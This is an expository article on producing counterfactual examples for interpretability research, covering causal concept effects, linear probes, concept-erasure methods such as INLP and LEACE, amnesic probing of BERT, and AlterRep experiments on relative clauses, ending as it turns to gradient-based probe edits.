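# Linear probes and generative models as sources of counterfactual examples in interpretability research

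## Counterfactual examples and the ways of making them

Interpretability research studies what machine-learning models have learned and why they produce their outputs. Some of it deals with concepts, which are properties of a text that people can name and label, such as its topic, the gender of the person it describes or the grammatical number of a noun. To find out whether a model relies on a concept, a researcher can compare the model's output on a text with its output on a counterfactual example, which is the text as it would have been if that one concept had been different. The comparison takes one subtraction, but producing the counterfactual is harder, and the several methods for doing so differ widely in cost and accuracy.

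*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) illustrates its benchmark for explanation methods with the restaurant review "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter", rated four stars out of five. If the lobster is terrible instead and nothing else changes, the rating falls to two. A researcher might ask whether the quality of the food also drives the predictions of a classifier that predicts the star rating from the text.

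### Why comparing averages misleads

When food and service vary together, we can't measure how food affects a classifier's ratings just by comparing its average rating for reviews that praise the food with its average for reviews that criticize it. Suppose the classifier ignores food, and gives five stars when a review praises the service and two when it complains about it. Suppose also that 80 percent of the reviews that praise the food also praise the service, but only 20 percent of those that criticize the food do. The classifier then averages 4.4 stars on the good-food reviews and 2.6 on the bad-food ones, a difference of 1.8 stars, even though food has no effect on its ratings.

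Such a pattern usually comes from a confounder, a concept that influences both the concept under study and the rest of the text. How well a restaurant is run affects both the cooking and everything else the diner writes about. *CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from political news. The politician an article discusses influences the writer's choice of adjectives and much of the remaining text, so a correlation between adjectives and a classifier's output may be due to the politician rather than the adjectives.

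A causal graph shows these dependencies by drawing each variable as a point and each direct influence as an arrow. For the reviews, arrows run from food, service, ambiance and noise to the text, from the text to the classifier's rating, and from the restaurant's management to the food and service. The do-operator, from computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of causation, describes an intervention on the graph. The expression do(C = 1) means setting the concept C to 1 from outside, regardless of what would ordinarily determine it. Setting food to "good" in this way gives both well-run and badly run restaurants good food and leaves their service unchanged.

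With this operator Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, defined the quantity that the averages failed to measure. The causal concept effect of a two-valued concept C on a model f is

E[f(X) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(X) | do(C = 0)]

where X is the input, f(X) is the model's output and E is the average over inputs. Writing plain "C = 1" and "C = 0" in place of the two interventions gives back the misleading comparison, because it averages over reviews that merely happen to have good or bad food.

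The individual effect is the effect for a single text x. It equals f(x′) − f(x), where x′ is the text that the same circumstances would have produced with the other value of C. These circumstances include the diner, the evening and the accidents of phrasing.

Both definitions assume that one concept can be changed without changing the others, an assumption Goyal and colleagues state explicitly. It fails for concepts that exclude one another, and it is harder to apply when one concept influences another. For example, if an editor swaps the politician in a news article, whether the topics and adjectives should also change depends on the causal graph. Two researchers who draw different graphs may reasonably want different counterfactuals for the same article.

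### Reading a concept and using it

Before anyone tried to measure such effects inside language models, researchers commonly used a less demanding method called probing. A neural network processes a text in steps called layers, and each layer computes a vector of numbers for every word or for the whole text. This vector is the model's representation, or activation, of the word or text. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a concept from these vectors. For a concept with two values, it finds a direction in the space of representations and predicts the value from the side of a dividing plane on which a vector falls. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), reports that probing flourished between 2016 and 2019 and produced a rich catalogue of the information that activations contain.

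An accurate probe shows that a concept can be recovered from a representation, but not that the model uses it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed the difference in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained sentence encoders, models that turn a sentence into one vector, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Some encoders saw only sentence pairs whose main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help them with the task. Probes still recovered tense from these encoders with 78 to 83 percent accuracy, where guessing gives 50 percent. Accuracy was within about two points of that for encoders trained on the same amount of data with mixed tenses. (The probes had a small hidden layer and so were not strictly linear, but this does not affect the argument.) Much of the information about tense came from the pretrained word vectors used at the start of training. With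 random word vectors instead, accuracy fell to between 60 and 63 percent.

More recently, *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) studied six sizes of Pythia, a family of language models with snapshots released from throughout training. From the first snapshot examined, a linear probe could read the target variable almost perfectly at every size. But in 43 of 48 combinations of model and snapshot, pushing the activations along the probe's direction changed the model's answer no more than pushing them in random directions did. A push at a single layer is a weak intervention, so the result does not prove that the models ignored the variable, but it does undercut the assumption that a direction good for reading a concept is also good for changing behaviour.

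Confounding can also make a probe-based method give wrong results. Goyal and colleagues trained an image classifier to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, with 90 percent of the horizontal bars red and 90 percent of the vertical bars green. When they repainted the test bars in the other colour, the classifier's predictions stayed the same, so the causal concept effect of colour was zero. They also applied TCAV, which trains a linear classifier to find a direction for a concept and then measures how sensitive the output is to movement along it. TCAV gave colour a score of 1.0, the highest possible, likely because colour and orientation were so closely correlated in the data that the direction for colour also encoded orientation. When colours were balanced across the two classes, TCAV correctly gave colour a score of zero.

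In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) explain what probes can show using Pearl's ladder, which ranks causal questions by the evidence they need. Questions on the lowest rung are about association, or whether two things occur together. Those on the middle rung are about the average effect of an intervention, and those on the top rung are about what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. A probe supplies evidence only for the lowest rung. They write that being able to decode a concept with a probe "does not imply the model's computations depend on" it. They also annotated 186 claims from 50 papers about the internals of models, and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. This was a pilot, and assigning verbs such as "encodes" to a rung took some judgement.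 They blame unsettled terminology more than bad findings.

### Three ways to make the counterfactual

Getting from reading to use requires an intervention, and researchers have intervened at different points between the text and the output.

The approach that takes the least work is to edit the model's activations. A researcher trains a linear probe for the concept, alters the representation along the direction the probe finds, and lets the rest of the model continue from the altered vector. This produces a counterfactual representation without new text or changes to the model's weights. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) uses this method, partly because changing the input is difficult, to test which grammatical properties the language model BERT needs for predicting words. The method requires labelled examples of the concept and access to the model's internals, so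 outsiders can't use it on models they can reach only through a company's interface.

The second approach retrains the encoder, the part of the model that turns text into representations, so that it ignores the concept. In CausaLM, Feder and colleagues train a copy of BERT further until it no longer represents the chosen concept but still represents control concepts that they suspect are confounders. They then compare the predictions of a classifier that uses the original encoder with those of one that uses the altered copy.

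CausaLM produces counterfactual representations rather than text, though the literature often groups it with generative methods. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026), for instance, lists it under "Counterfactual Generation" beside methods that do write new text. Feder and colleagues (2021) chose to work with representations because they judged that generating a realistic text that differed in only one concept was still intractable in most cases, and that rewriting by hand cost too much for large datasets. Their method retrains the encoder. Elazar and colleagues rejected this kind of retraining for their study because it changes the model they wanted to learn about. Any side effect of the extra training can also be mistaken for an effect of the concept.

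The third approach is to rewrite the text and feed the new version to the unchanged model. For CEBaB, crowdworkers edited 2,299 restaurant reviews to change one aspect of the meal, and five workers checked each edit. This brought the collection to 15,089 texts. Goyal and colleagues had earlier used a generative model to make counterfactual images. A language model can now rewrite text from a prompt, and Toker and colleagues compare four ways of writing that prompt. A practical advantage of rewritten text is that a person can read it and check whether the intended aspect, such as the service, has changed. The approach also works on any model that accepts text, even if researchers can't access its activations.

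Matching is a shortcut that avoids both editing and writing. The researcher searches a collection for an existing text that has the desired value of the concept and otherwise resembles the original, then uses it in place of the counterfactual. For a restaurant review, this might be a review by another diner who enjoyed the decor, disliked the waiter and hated the lobster. The quality of the match depends on the collection and on how resemblance is measured.

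### Erasure and value change

The methods also differ in what they do to the concept. Erasure removes it from the representation, so the model must produce its output without it. A value change replaces one value with another, such as singular with plural.

The geometry is simple for a probe with a single direction. Let h be the representation and w the probe's direction, scaled to length one, and let the dividing plane pass through the origin. The number w·h then says how far h lies from the plane, and on which side. Erasure moves the vector onto the plane, where the probe can no longer tell the two values apart:

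h − (w·h)w

A value change carries it through to the mirror-image point on the other side:

h − 2(w·h)w

In *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) applied the second operation with several directions at once and a factor that strengthens the change. Elazar and colleagues used the first operation, erasure, also with many directions. CausaLM erases too, but does so by retraining the model.

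The choice between erasing a concept and changing its value affects the size of the measured effect. If everything after the edited layer were linear, the mirror image would shift the output by exactly twice as much as the erasure. Real models are not linear, so the ratio will vary, but the two methods still measure different quantities. The causal concept effect as defined above compares two values of a concept, so a value change matches it more closely. Feder and colleagues acknowledge the difference and describe their own target as the effect of a concept being present at all. They sum the absolute changes in the predicted probabilities, which discards the direction of the effect.

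Abraham and colleagues rewrite the lobster review in both ways. Making the lobster terrible lowers the rating from four stars to two, and removing any mention of food lowers it to three. Leaving the food out of a text is not quite the same as erasing it from a representation. The model can still use the fact that the diner said nothing about the food, whereas complete erasure would remove even that information. The two methods are most similar when absence is one of the concept's values. Toker and colleagues therefore tested a linear erasure method only on their medical dataset, where a patient either has a symptom or does not.

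### Cost, fidelity and assumptions

The quality of a counterfactual depends on the resources available and the assumptions one is willing to make. A method may require labels for the concept, computation, people's time and access to the model, and these do not reduce neatly to one number. A linear edit takes little computation once the labels exist, but for a rare concept, collecting the labels may take most of the effort.

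Fidelity has two parts. The counterfactual should differ from the original only in the intended concept, and the resulting estimate should be close to the true effect. For edits to representations, researchers divide the first part into completeness, which is how fully the edit changes the targeted concept, and selectivity, which is how little it changes other concepts. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, describe a tension between the two, since a more powerful edit may remove more of the targeted concept but also change other concepts more. An edit can also fail by producing an off-distribution activation, a vector unlike any that the model would compute from a real text. The output may then change because the vector is unusual, regardless of the concept's effect. Rewritten texts mostly avoid this problem, but a writer who changes the lobster from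 excellent to terrible can easily make the whole review more negative.

Linear editing takes the fewest resources of these methods, but it depends most on assumptions about the representation. It assumes that the model encodes the concept along a limited set of directions, which Davies and Khakzar call the linear subspace hypothesis. They cite evidence against this hypothesis for some properties of BERT. After an edit had removed everything a linear probe could find at one layer, new linear probes could often read the property again at a later layer, so some of the information had evidently survived in a form the edit did not affect. Rewriting the text does not require the hypothesis, because the model computes its own representation of the new version. However, the rewrite itself may be flawed, since the human or machine writing it has to change one concept and leave everything else as it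 would have been.

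## Erasing a concept with linear probes: part of speech in BERT

Google trained BERT, which it released in 2018, to fill in hidden words. Knowing a word's part of speech should help, since "the" is far more likely to come before a noun than before a verb. A linear probe can predict a word's part of speech from BERT's final layer with about 92 percent accuracy. Elazar and colleagues erased this information in their amnesic probing experiments and counted how many words BERT still predicted correctly.

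The experiments covered six properties. Two were versions of part of speech, one with 12 coarse categories such as noun and verb and one with 45 finer ones. The third was the dependency label, which gives a word's grammatical relation to another word and has 41 kinds. The other three were the named-entity label, which marks the names of people, places and the like, whether a word begins a phrase, and whether it ends one. Every test ran both with the word visible in the sentence and with it hidden. BERT predicts 94 percent of visible words correctly and 57 percent of hidden ones. The visible setting is useful despite being easier, because most probing studies examine representations of visible words.

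### Iterative nullspace projection

The erasing was done by iterative nullspace projection, or INLP, which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, had designed to remove gender from word vectors. It has three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the representations.
2. Project every representation onto the classifier's null space, the set of vectors to which the classifier gives a score of zero.
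3. Train a new classifier on the projected vectors and project again, until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common label.

In two dimensions, take the representation h = (3, 1) and a probe with direction w = (1, 0). The probe's score is w·h = 3, and its null space is the vertical axis. The projection is the single-direction erasure described earlier:

(3, 1) − 3 × (1, 0) = (0, 1)

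The second coordinate is unchanged.

One round is often not enough. Suppose that the average vector is (3, 1) for plural nouns and (−3, −1) for singular ones. After the first projection, the averages are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so a second classifier can still separate the nouns by their vertical coordinate. A second round, with w = (0, 1), sends every vector to (0, 0), which removes grammatical number along with everything else the two coordinates encoded. Removing only the direction that joins the two original averages would have made them equal and left one dimension intact.

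BERT's vectors have 768 coordinates, so each direction removed unnecessarily is a much smaller share of the vector, but these losses add up. When a concept has many values, each classifier has a direction for every value, so a single round for dependency labels can remove 41 directions.

INLP also removes only what linear classifiers can detect. In the original experiment with word vectors, a linear classifier distinguished male-associated from female-associated words with 100 percent accuracy before INLP and 49 percent after 35 rounds. A small neural network trained on the edited vectors still reached 85 percent.

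### What BERT lost

Any large edit is likely to harm a model, whatever it removes. As a control, Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of randomly chosen directions and measured word prediction again. These are the results for visible words, in percent except for the number of directions:

| Property erased | Probe accuracy before erasure | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random removal |
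|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named-entity label | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Accuracy fell most when dependency labels were erased, but this is the least informative result in the table. The erasure removed 738 of BERT's 768 directions, leaving only 30, and random removal did nearly as much damage. The result for coarse part of speech is more convincing, because erasure lowered accuracy by 32 points and random removal lowered it by fewer than five. When the words were hidden, erasing coarse part of speech lowered accuracy from 57 to 33 percent, while random removal lowered it only to 55 percent.

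Erasing phrase boundaries from the final layer, by contrast, did not hurt BERT's prediction of visible words, even though probes detected the boundaries with 83 to 85 percent accuracy. Always guessing the most common answer gives about 59 percent. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers but not in the last.

Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from erasure was close to zero. This is weak evidence on its own, because with six data points a correlation must be about 0.89 or higher to be statistically significant by the usual standard. The individual cases are clearer evidence. Probes predicted named-entity labels most accurately, although always guessing the most common label is already 86 percent accurate. They also predicted phrase boundaries more accurately than dependency labels, but erasing phrase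 boundaries made no difference.

A second control tested whether the erasure had removed more than the intended property. The researchers attached a code for the correct label to each edited vector and retrained the layers that followed. If only the label was missing, accuracy should recover. For coarse part of speech, it rose to 97 percent, slightly above the original level because the labels themselves are helpful. For dependency labels, it reached only 74 percent, so the edit had destroyed other information too.

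The damage also varied greatly by type of word. When words were hidden, erasing coarse part of speech cut accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82 to 17 percent, and on conjunctions from 78 to 4 percent. Accuracy fell less on nouns, from 43 to 34 percent, and on verbs, from 47 to 35 percent. In the sentences the researchers inspected by hand, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say".

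### LEACE: equal means and the smallest edit

INLP finds by trial how many directions to remove. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) instead proved that an edit defeats all linear classifiers exactly when it gives the representations the same mean for every value of the concept. After such an edit, no linear classifier can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess under any loss function that is convex in the classifier's output. These loss functions include the cross-entropy loss used in logistic regression.

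If all classes share one mean, a linear classifier does no better than a constant guess. Its average output over a class equals its output at the class mean, and by Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex loss over the class is at least as large as the loss at that average output. Always guessing the output at the shared mean therefore does at least as well as the classifier. Conversely, if the means differ, adding a small linear term in the direction of the difference to the best constant guess lowers the cross-entropy loss.

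The theorem does not cover accuracy, because accuracy is not a convex loss. If one coordinate is −1, −1 and 2 for three nouns and 0 for three verbs, both classes have a mean of zero, yet a threshold at −0.5 classifies five of the six words correctly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes a similar point about AUROC, which measures how well a score ranks members of one class above members of another. A linear score can still be useful for ranking when the class means are equal. The guarantee also applies only to the dataset as a whole, so an edit can hide gender across a collection of biographies but leave it detectable among the biographies of nurses.

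LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, makes the means equal with a formula that requires no classifier:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here x is a representation and μ is the average representation. The matrix W "whitens" the data, rescaling and rotating them until every direction has the same variance and no two directions are correlated. P keeps only the directions in the whitened space that correlate with the concept's labels, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. The formula therefore subtracts the part of x that correlates with the concept. For a concept with k values, this removes at most k − 1 directions. The formula uses only means and covariances.

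LEACE gives the lowest mean squared distance between the original and edited vectors of any edit that multiplies the vector by a matrix, adds a constant, and makes the class means equal. The same edit is still the best if distance counts more in some directions than in others, as long as the distance comes from an inner product.

An example from the paper shows how LEACE differs from an ordinary projection. Let the label z and the first coordinate x₁ each be +1 or −1, independently of each other, and let the second coordinate be x₂ = x₁ + z. All the information about the label is in x₂. An ordinary projection sets x₂ to zero, which erases the label with a mean squared change of 2. LEACE replaces x₂ with x₁, which also erases the label but with a mean squared change of only 1. For example, the point (1, 2) becomes (1, 1) instead of (1, 0). The smaller change does not guarantee a small effect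 on the model's output or on other concepts, because the formula measures only distance between vectors.

R-LACE, an earlier method introduced in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* by Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), treats erasure as a game between two players. One trains a linear classifier to detect the concept, and the other chooses a fixed number of directions to remove so that the classifier fails. They take turns until neither can improve much. In BERT's representations of short biographies, removing a single direction lowered the accuracy of gender prediction from 99 to 52 percent, about the level of guessing. INLP needed about 100 directions, and it lowered the accuracy of profession prediction from 79 to 72 percent, whereas R-LACE hardly changed it. Belrose and colleagues found that LEACE was about a hundred times faster than R-LACE on a similar task.

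### Repeating the experiment with smaller edits

With an eraser that removes fewer directions, researchers could check how much of the original damage came from losing part of speech rather than from losing hundreds of directions. Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment on BERT with visible words and 18 coarse tags, editing one layer at a time. LEACE removed 17 directions per layer, while INLP removed 360. With LEACE, word prediction changed only mildly until layer 8 and was damaged most at layer 11. With INLP, the greatest damage came at layer 6, so the layer where part of speech appeared to matter most depended on the eraser.

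They also used LEACE to erase part of speech from every layer of larger language models in turn, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. In Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, this raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. An older linear eraser, SAL, raised it to 3.24, and they concluded that using only SAL would have led them to overestimate the importance of part of speech.

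But even LEACE may have done more than remove part of speech. After scrubbing, the two largest Pythia models had errors of 3.57 and 3.20 bits, while a baseline that ignores context and guesses from word frequencies has an error of 2.66 bits. Losing access to part of speech alone should not make a model worse than that baseline, so the edited activations probably disrupted the later layers in other ways.

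*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) is the fullest revision of amnesic probing. For each value of a concept, mean projection takes the average representation of words with that value, subtracts the average of all other words, and removes the resulting direction. It does this only once per value. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens, Sommerauer and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method and found that one such projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, while disturbing the similarities between other words less.

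The 2025 study covered only dependency labels and both versions of part of speech, because the data for the other three properties were no longer available. The table shows the percentage accuracy of word prediction after erasure, with the accuracy after removing the same number of random directions in brackets. Without any edit, accuracy was 94.1 percent.

| Method | Dependency label | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
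|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, original study | 7.1 (12.3) | 12.3 (56.5) | 61.9 (89.7) |
| INLP, 2025 rerun | 8.7 (4.7) | 14.6 (4.9) | 73.0 (90.2) |
| Mean projection | 79.5 (94.0) | 65.4 (93.9) | 86.9 (94.1) |
| LEACE | 86.8 (93.7) | 71.0 (94.0) | 90.2 (94.0) |

With INLP, removing random directions did more harm than removing the directions for dependency labels or fine part of speech, so two of the three properties failed the random control. For fine part of speech, this contradicts the original study, where erasure did far more damage than the control. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to randomness in INLP's classifier training, which affects how many rounds it needs. Their run removed 765 directions for fine part of speech, compared with 585 in the original study.

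Mean projection and LEACE removed at most 45 directions for any property. Random edits of that size hardly changed BERT's predictions, so the remaining drops in accuracy are much easier to attribute to the targeted directions. These drops are also far smaller than in the original study. Erasing dependency labels lowered accuracy by 87 points there, but by 15 with mean projection and 7 with LEACE. Fine part of speech also became the most important of the three properties. Restoring the correct labels brought accuracy back to about 97 percent in every case with the two newer methods, but only to 87 percent after INLP's edit for dependency labels.

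So the original claim that BERT uses part of speech held up, but the estimate of how much BERT uses it did not. The new estimates are also uncertain, since mean projection and LEACE both passed the controls but differ by a factor of two on dependency labels. The figures come from a single run, though other runs reportedly gave similar results.

The finding about word types also held. Erasing coarse part of speech with either method still lowered performance on visible determiners by 68 points and had no effect on verbs.

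### Does the edit remove only the concept?

Each of these drops measures the effect of a concept only if the concept lies in a linear subspace of the representations and removing that subspace leaves other concepts intact. The edit is incomplete if the concept does not lie entirely in such a subspace. If removing the subspace also damages other concepts, the effect of that damage is wrongly attributed to the concept under study.

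Later layers can recover erased properties, which counts against the first part. When Elazar and colleagues erased coarse part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, new probes on later layers came within 6 to 13 points of their normal accuracy. They say INLP removes only an approximation of the property, and they advise caution about causal interpretations.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, challenge the second part. It was already clear that a probe would use correlated features that improved its accuracy, but they proved that it may also use ones that don't. Their proof assumes conditions that should favour a probe that uses only the concept's features, in which some coordinates encode only the concept, others encode only the model's main task, and the concept's coordinates alone classify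 every example correctly.

When several boundaries are perfectly accurate, a maximum-margin classifier uses the one farthest from the nearest examples, and that boundary may depend on the main task as well as the concept. Suppose the first coordinate encodes the concept and the second the main task, and the examples nearest the boundary are (1, 1) for one value of the concept and (−1, −1) for the other. The clean probe w = (1, 0) has a margin of 1, while a probe tilted to (1, 1)/√2 has a margin of √2, or about 1.41. If the remaining examples are far enough away, training will produce the tilted probe.

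Projecting the earlier vector h = (3, 1) onto the null space of the tilted probe gives

(3, 1) − (2, 2) = (1, −1)

With the clean probe the result was (0, 1). Now some of the concept remains in the first coordinate, and the second has changed sign. A classifier that uses only the second coordinate would reverse its prediction, even though it doesn't depend on the concept. Later rounds of INLP can't repair this mixing, and enough rounds can destroy the whole representation.

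Kumar and colleagues then tested INLP on classifiers they had trained not to use a given concept. In one test, the classifier judged whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". The training examples either all contained negation words or all lacked them, so the classifier had no reason to rely on negation, and erasing it should not have changed the classifier's accuracy. But whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data given to INLP, accuracy eventually fell to the level of random guessing. A researcher using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that the classifier relied on negation.

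Some of that collapse comes from running INLP for many rounds, which LEACE and mean projection avoid. But these methods still remove information about correlated concepts, which follows from the theorem behind LEACE. Once the edit makes the class means equal, every linear function of the edited representation has the same average for every value of the concept. If nouns tend to come later in a sentence than determiners, a linear estimate of a word's position must have the same average for both after the edit, so the edit has removed some information about position along with part of speech. A newer method, SPLINCE, also requires the edit to preserve the covariance between the representation and the labels of the main task, which protects one chosen correlate.

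In the BERT experiments, the most obvious correlate of part of speech is the word itself. A few words, chiefly "the" and "a", make up most of the determiners in English text, so a direction that separates determiners from other words also helps to identify "the". Erasing that direction could ruin BERT's predictions of "the" even if BERT made no use of the category. The controls don't rule this out, because random directions have no special connection with "the", and retrained layers that receive the label "determiner" can guess "the" and be right much of the time. The large losses on determiners and conjunctions, the most stable result in this line of work, could therefore occur either because BERT uses part of speech or because the erasure removes information about particular words.

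Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) defend such methods in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* They argue that the critics' earlier tests showed whether a model could be retrained to use a concept after its removal, while amnesic probing tests whether a fixed model already uses it. The distinction is sound, but the objection does not apply to the main INLP tests by Kumar and colleagues, who kept the task classifier frozen and put the experiments with retraining in an appendix. Those tests still differ from Elazar's, because the classifiers had been fine-tuned for a single task and the researchers controlled how strongly it correlated with the concept. For a pretrained model predicting ordinary text, how far the problem distorts results depends on correlations that nobody controlled. Canby and colleagues also object, more convincingly, that the critics had tested only linear erasure,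 and not edits that change a concept's value, such as AlterRep, which reuses the directions that INLP finds.

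## Changing a concept's value: verb agreement in BERT and the board in Othello-GPT

Erasing a concept leaves a model with a representation that ordinary text hardly ever produces. The subject of an English verb is singular or plural, and no sentence gives BERT a subject with no number. Changing singular to plural aims for a representation that some real sentence could have produced. It also allows a more specific test, because we can use grammar to predict which word the model should now prefer, whereas after erasure we can predict only that it will make more mistakes.

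### How AlterRep moves a representation

AlterRep, which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2021, starts from the directions that INLP finds. It splits each representation into a concept part, which lies along those directions, and a null-space part, which is everything else. It leaves the null-space part alone and sets the sign and size of the concept part. For a concept with a positive and a negative value, the two counterfactual representations are

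h⁺ = n + α Σ |w·h| w

h⁻ = n − α Σ |w·h| w

where n is the null-space part of h, the sum runs over all the directions w, each of length one and at right angles to the others, and α is a scale that the researcher chooses.

With the earlier example of h = (3, 1) and w = (1, 0), the concept part is (3, 0) and the null-space part is (0, 1). Erasure would leave (0, 1). The negative counterfactual is the mirror image, (−3, 1), at scale 1 and (−12, 1) at scale 4, which Ravfogel and colleagues used in their main experiments. The positive counterfactual is (3, 1) at scale 1, the same as h, but (12, 1) at scale 4. So at scale 4, even the representation of a word that already has the desired value moves, farther from the boundary between the two values.

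The scale α makes the size of a measured effect hard to interpret. Erasure moves this vector by 3, the negative counterfactual at scale 4 moves it by 15, and the positive one moves it by 9. An AlterRep experiment can therefore show whether a model uses a concept and in which direction the concept pushes the output, but it does not estimate the causal concept effect unless something outside the method fixes α. The edit also multiplies the vector's original distance from the plane, so a vector at (0.1, 1), which the probe can barely classify, moves only to (−0.4, 1), still close to the plane.

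When INLP supplies several directions, AlterRep gives the vector's component along each one the sign of the chosen value. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that all the original classifiers will then predict that value. The proof doesn't cover the model's later layers, which may respond to the edited vector differently. A large α also risks an off-distribution activation, because few real words are likely to have vectors that all the classifiers assign to the same value by such wide margins.

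### Relative clauses

A relative clause describes a noun, as "the officers love" does in "The skater the officers love is happy." The verb "is" is outside the clause and agrees with "skater". A model that treated the verb as part of the clause would match it to "officers" and predict "are". Ravfogel and colleagues hid the verb, edited BERT's representation of it to encode that it was inside or outside the clause, and measured which form BERT assigned a higher probability.

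If BERT uses clause boundaries as English grammar requires, encoding the verb as inside the clause should make errors more likely, and encoding it as outside should make them less likely. Neither edit should affect the error rate when the two nouns have the same number or the sentence has no relative clause. If BERT has a general representation of relative clauses, directions learned from one type of clause should also work on other types.

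To find the directions, the researchers trained linear classifiers on 4,800 template sentences for each of five types of relative clause. They also wrote sentences with nearly the same words but no relative clause. For example, they paired "My cousin that liked the book hated movies" with "My cousin liked the book and hated movies", and "book" is inside a relative clause only in the first. The classifiers therefore couldn't succeed by recognizing particular words, which is a concern with the experiments on part of speech. The researchers used only past-tense verbs in the training sentences to keep information about number agreement out of the directions.

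They kept eight directions. This number trades completeness against selectivity, since running INLP for 768 rounds on BERT-base would have returned the whole space. The test sentences, 1,750 for each construction, all had "is" or "are" as the hidden verb. The researchers edited one layer at a time, let the remaining layers run as usual, and computed the probability of error as

P(wrong form) / (P(wrong form) + P(right form))

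In sentences whose two nouns differed in number, the 12-layer BERT-base had an error probability of about 8 percent before any edit. Encoding the verb as inside the clause raised the error probability when the edit was in layers 5 to 8, by as much as 14 percentage points in layer 7. Encoding the verb as outside the clause lowered the error probability by at most 2 points, in layer 6, and the error bars before and after the edit overlapped.

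Ravfogel and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how little room there was for improvement. In the sentences that BERT had originally got wrong, encoding the verb as outside the clause lowered the error probability by up to 16 percentage points. AlterRep's geometry may also contribute. If the classifiers initially place the hidden verb on the correct side of the plane, an edit at scale 4 moves it five times its original distance from the plane when it crosses, but only three times that distance when it stays on the same side.

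An arbitrary disturbance might also pull a confident answer towards even odds, whether the answer was right or wrong, so the experiment depends heavily on its controls. The researchers repeated it with ten random eight-dimensional subspaces, which caused very small changes in some cases, in a pattern that matched none of the predictions. Edits along the real directions made no significant difference in sentences whose nouns had the same number or in sentences without a relative clause, although general damage to the representation would probably have affected those sentences too.

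Directions learned from one type of relative clause also changed the errors on other types in the same way, but to a lesser extent. BERT-base apparently represents the boundary partly in a form shared across types and partly in a form specific to each type.

Probes detected the clause boundary accurately in every layer, but edits had the predicted effect only in the middle ones. One plausible reason is that BERT has already retrieved the subject's number by the last layers, so changing the boundary there is too late to affect the verb. Ravfogel and colleagues are more cautious about such null results than about positive ones, because the layers after the edit are nonlinear and may use the concept in a form that a linear edit cannot change.

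The method worked less well as the models got smaller:

| Model | Layers | Vector length | Layers where edits raised errors as predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 24 | 1,024 | 12 to 17 |
| BERT-base | 12 | 768 | 5 to 8 |
| BERT-medium | 8 | 512 | 4 and 5 |
| BERT-small | 4 | 512 | 2 |
| BERT-mini | 4 | 256 | 3 |
| BERT-tiny | 2 | 128 | none |

In the listed layers of the medium, small and mini models, encoding the verb as inside the clause raised the error probability, but encoding it as outside did not. Editing random subspaces also disturbed the smaller models more than the larger ones. Eight directions make up about 1 percent of the dimensions in BERT-base's vector but more than 6 percent in BERT-tiny's, so the same edit is cruder in a small model.

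The relative-clause experiment tests the direction of an effect and has no true counterfactual for comparison. In *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations*, Lemberger and Saillenfest (2024) changed a concept's value in text representations and compared a classifier's predictions on the edited representations with its predictions on texts that expressed the change in words. This check requires paired texts, which the linear edit itself does not need.

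### Following the gradient of a nonlinear probe

AlterRep cannot change a concept that no linear classifier can find. One alternative is to train a small neural network as the probe and use its gradient to move the representation in the direction that changes the probe's prediction fastest. Security researchers had developed this technique to make slight changes to an image that cause a classifier to mislabel it.

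The simplest version is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It takes one step:

h′ = h − ε · sign(∇L(h))

Here L is the probe's loss when the desired value is treated as the correct answer, ∇L(h) is its gradient with respect to the representation h, and ε is the most that any coordinate may change. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and moves the vector back within the limit whenever a step exceeds it. A third method, AutoAttack, combines several attacks.

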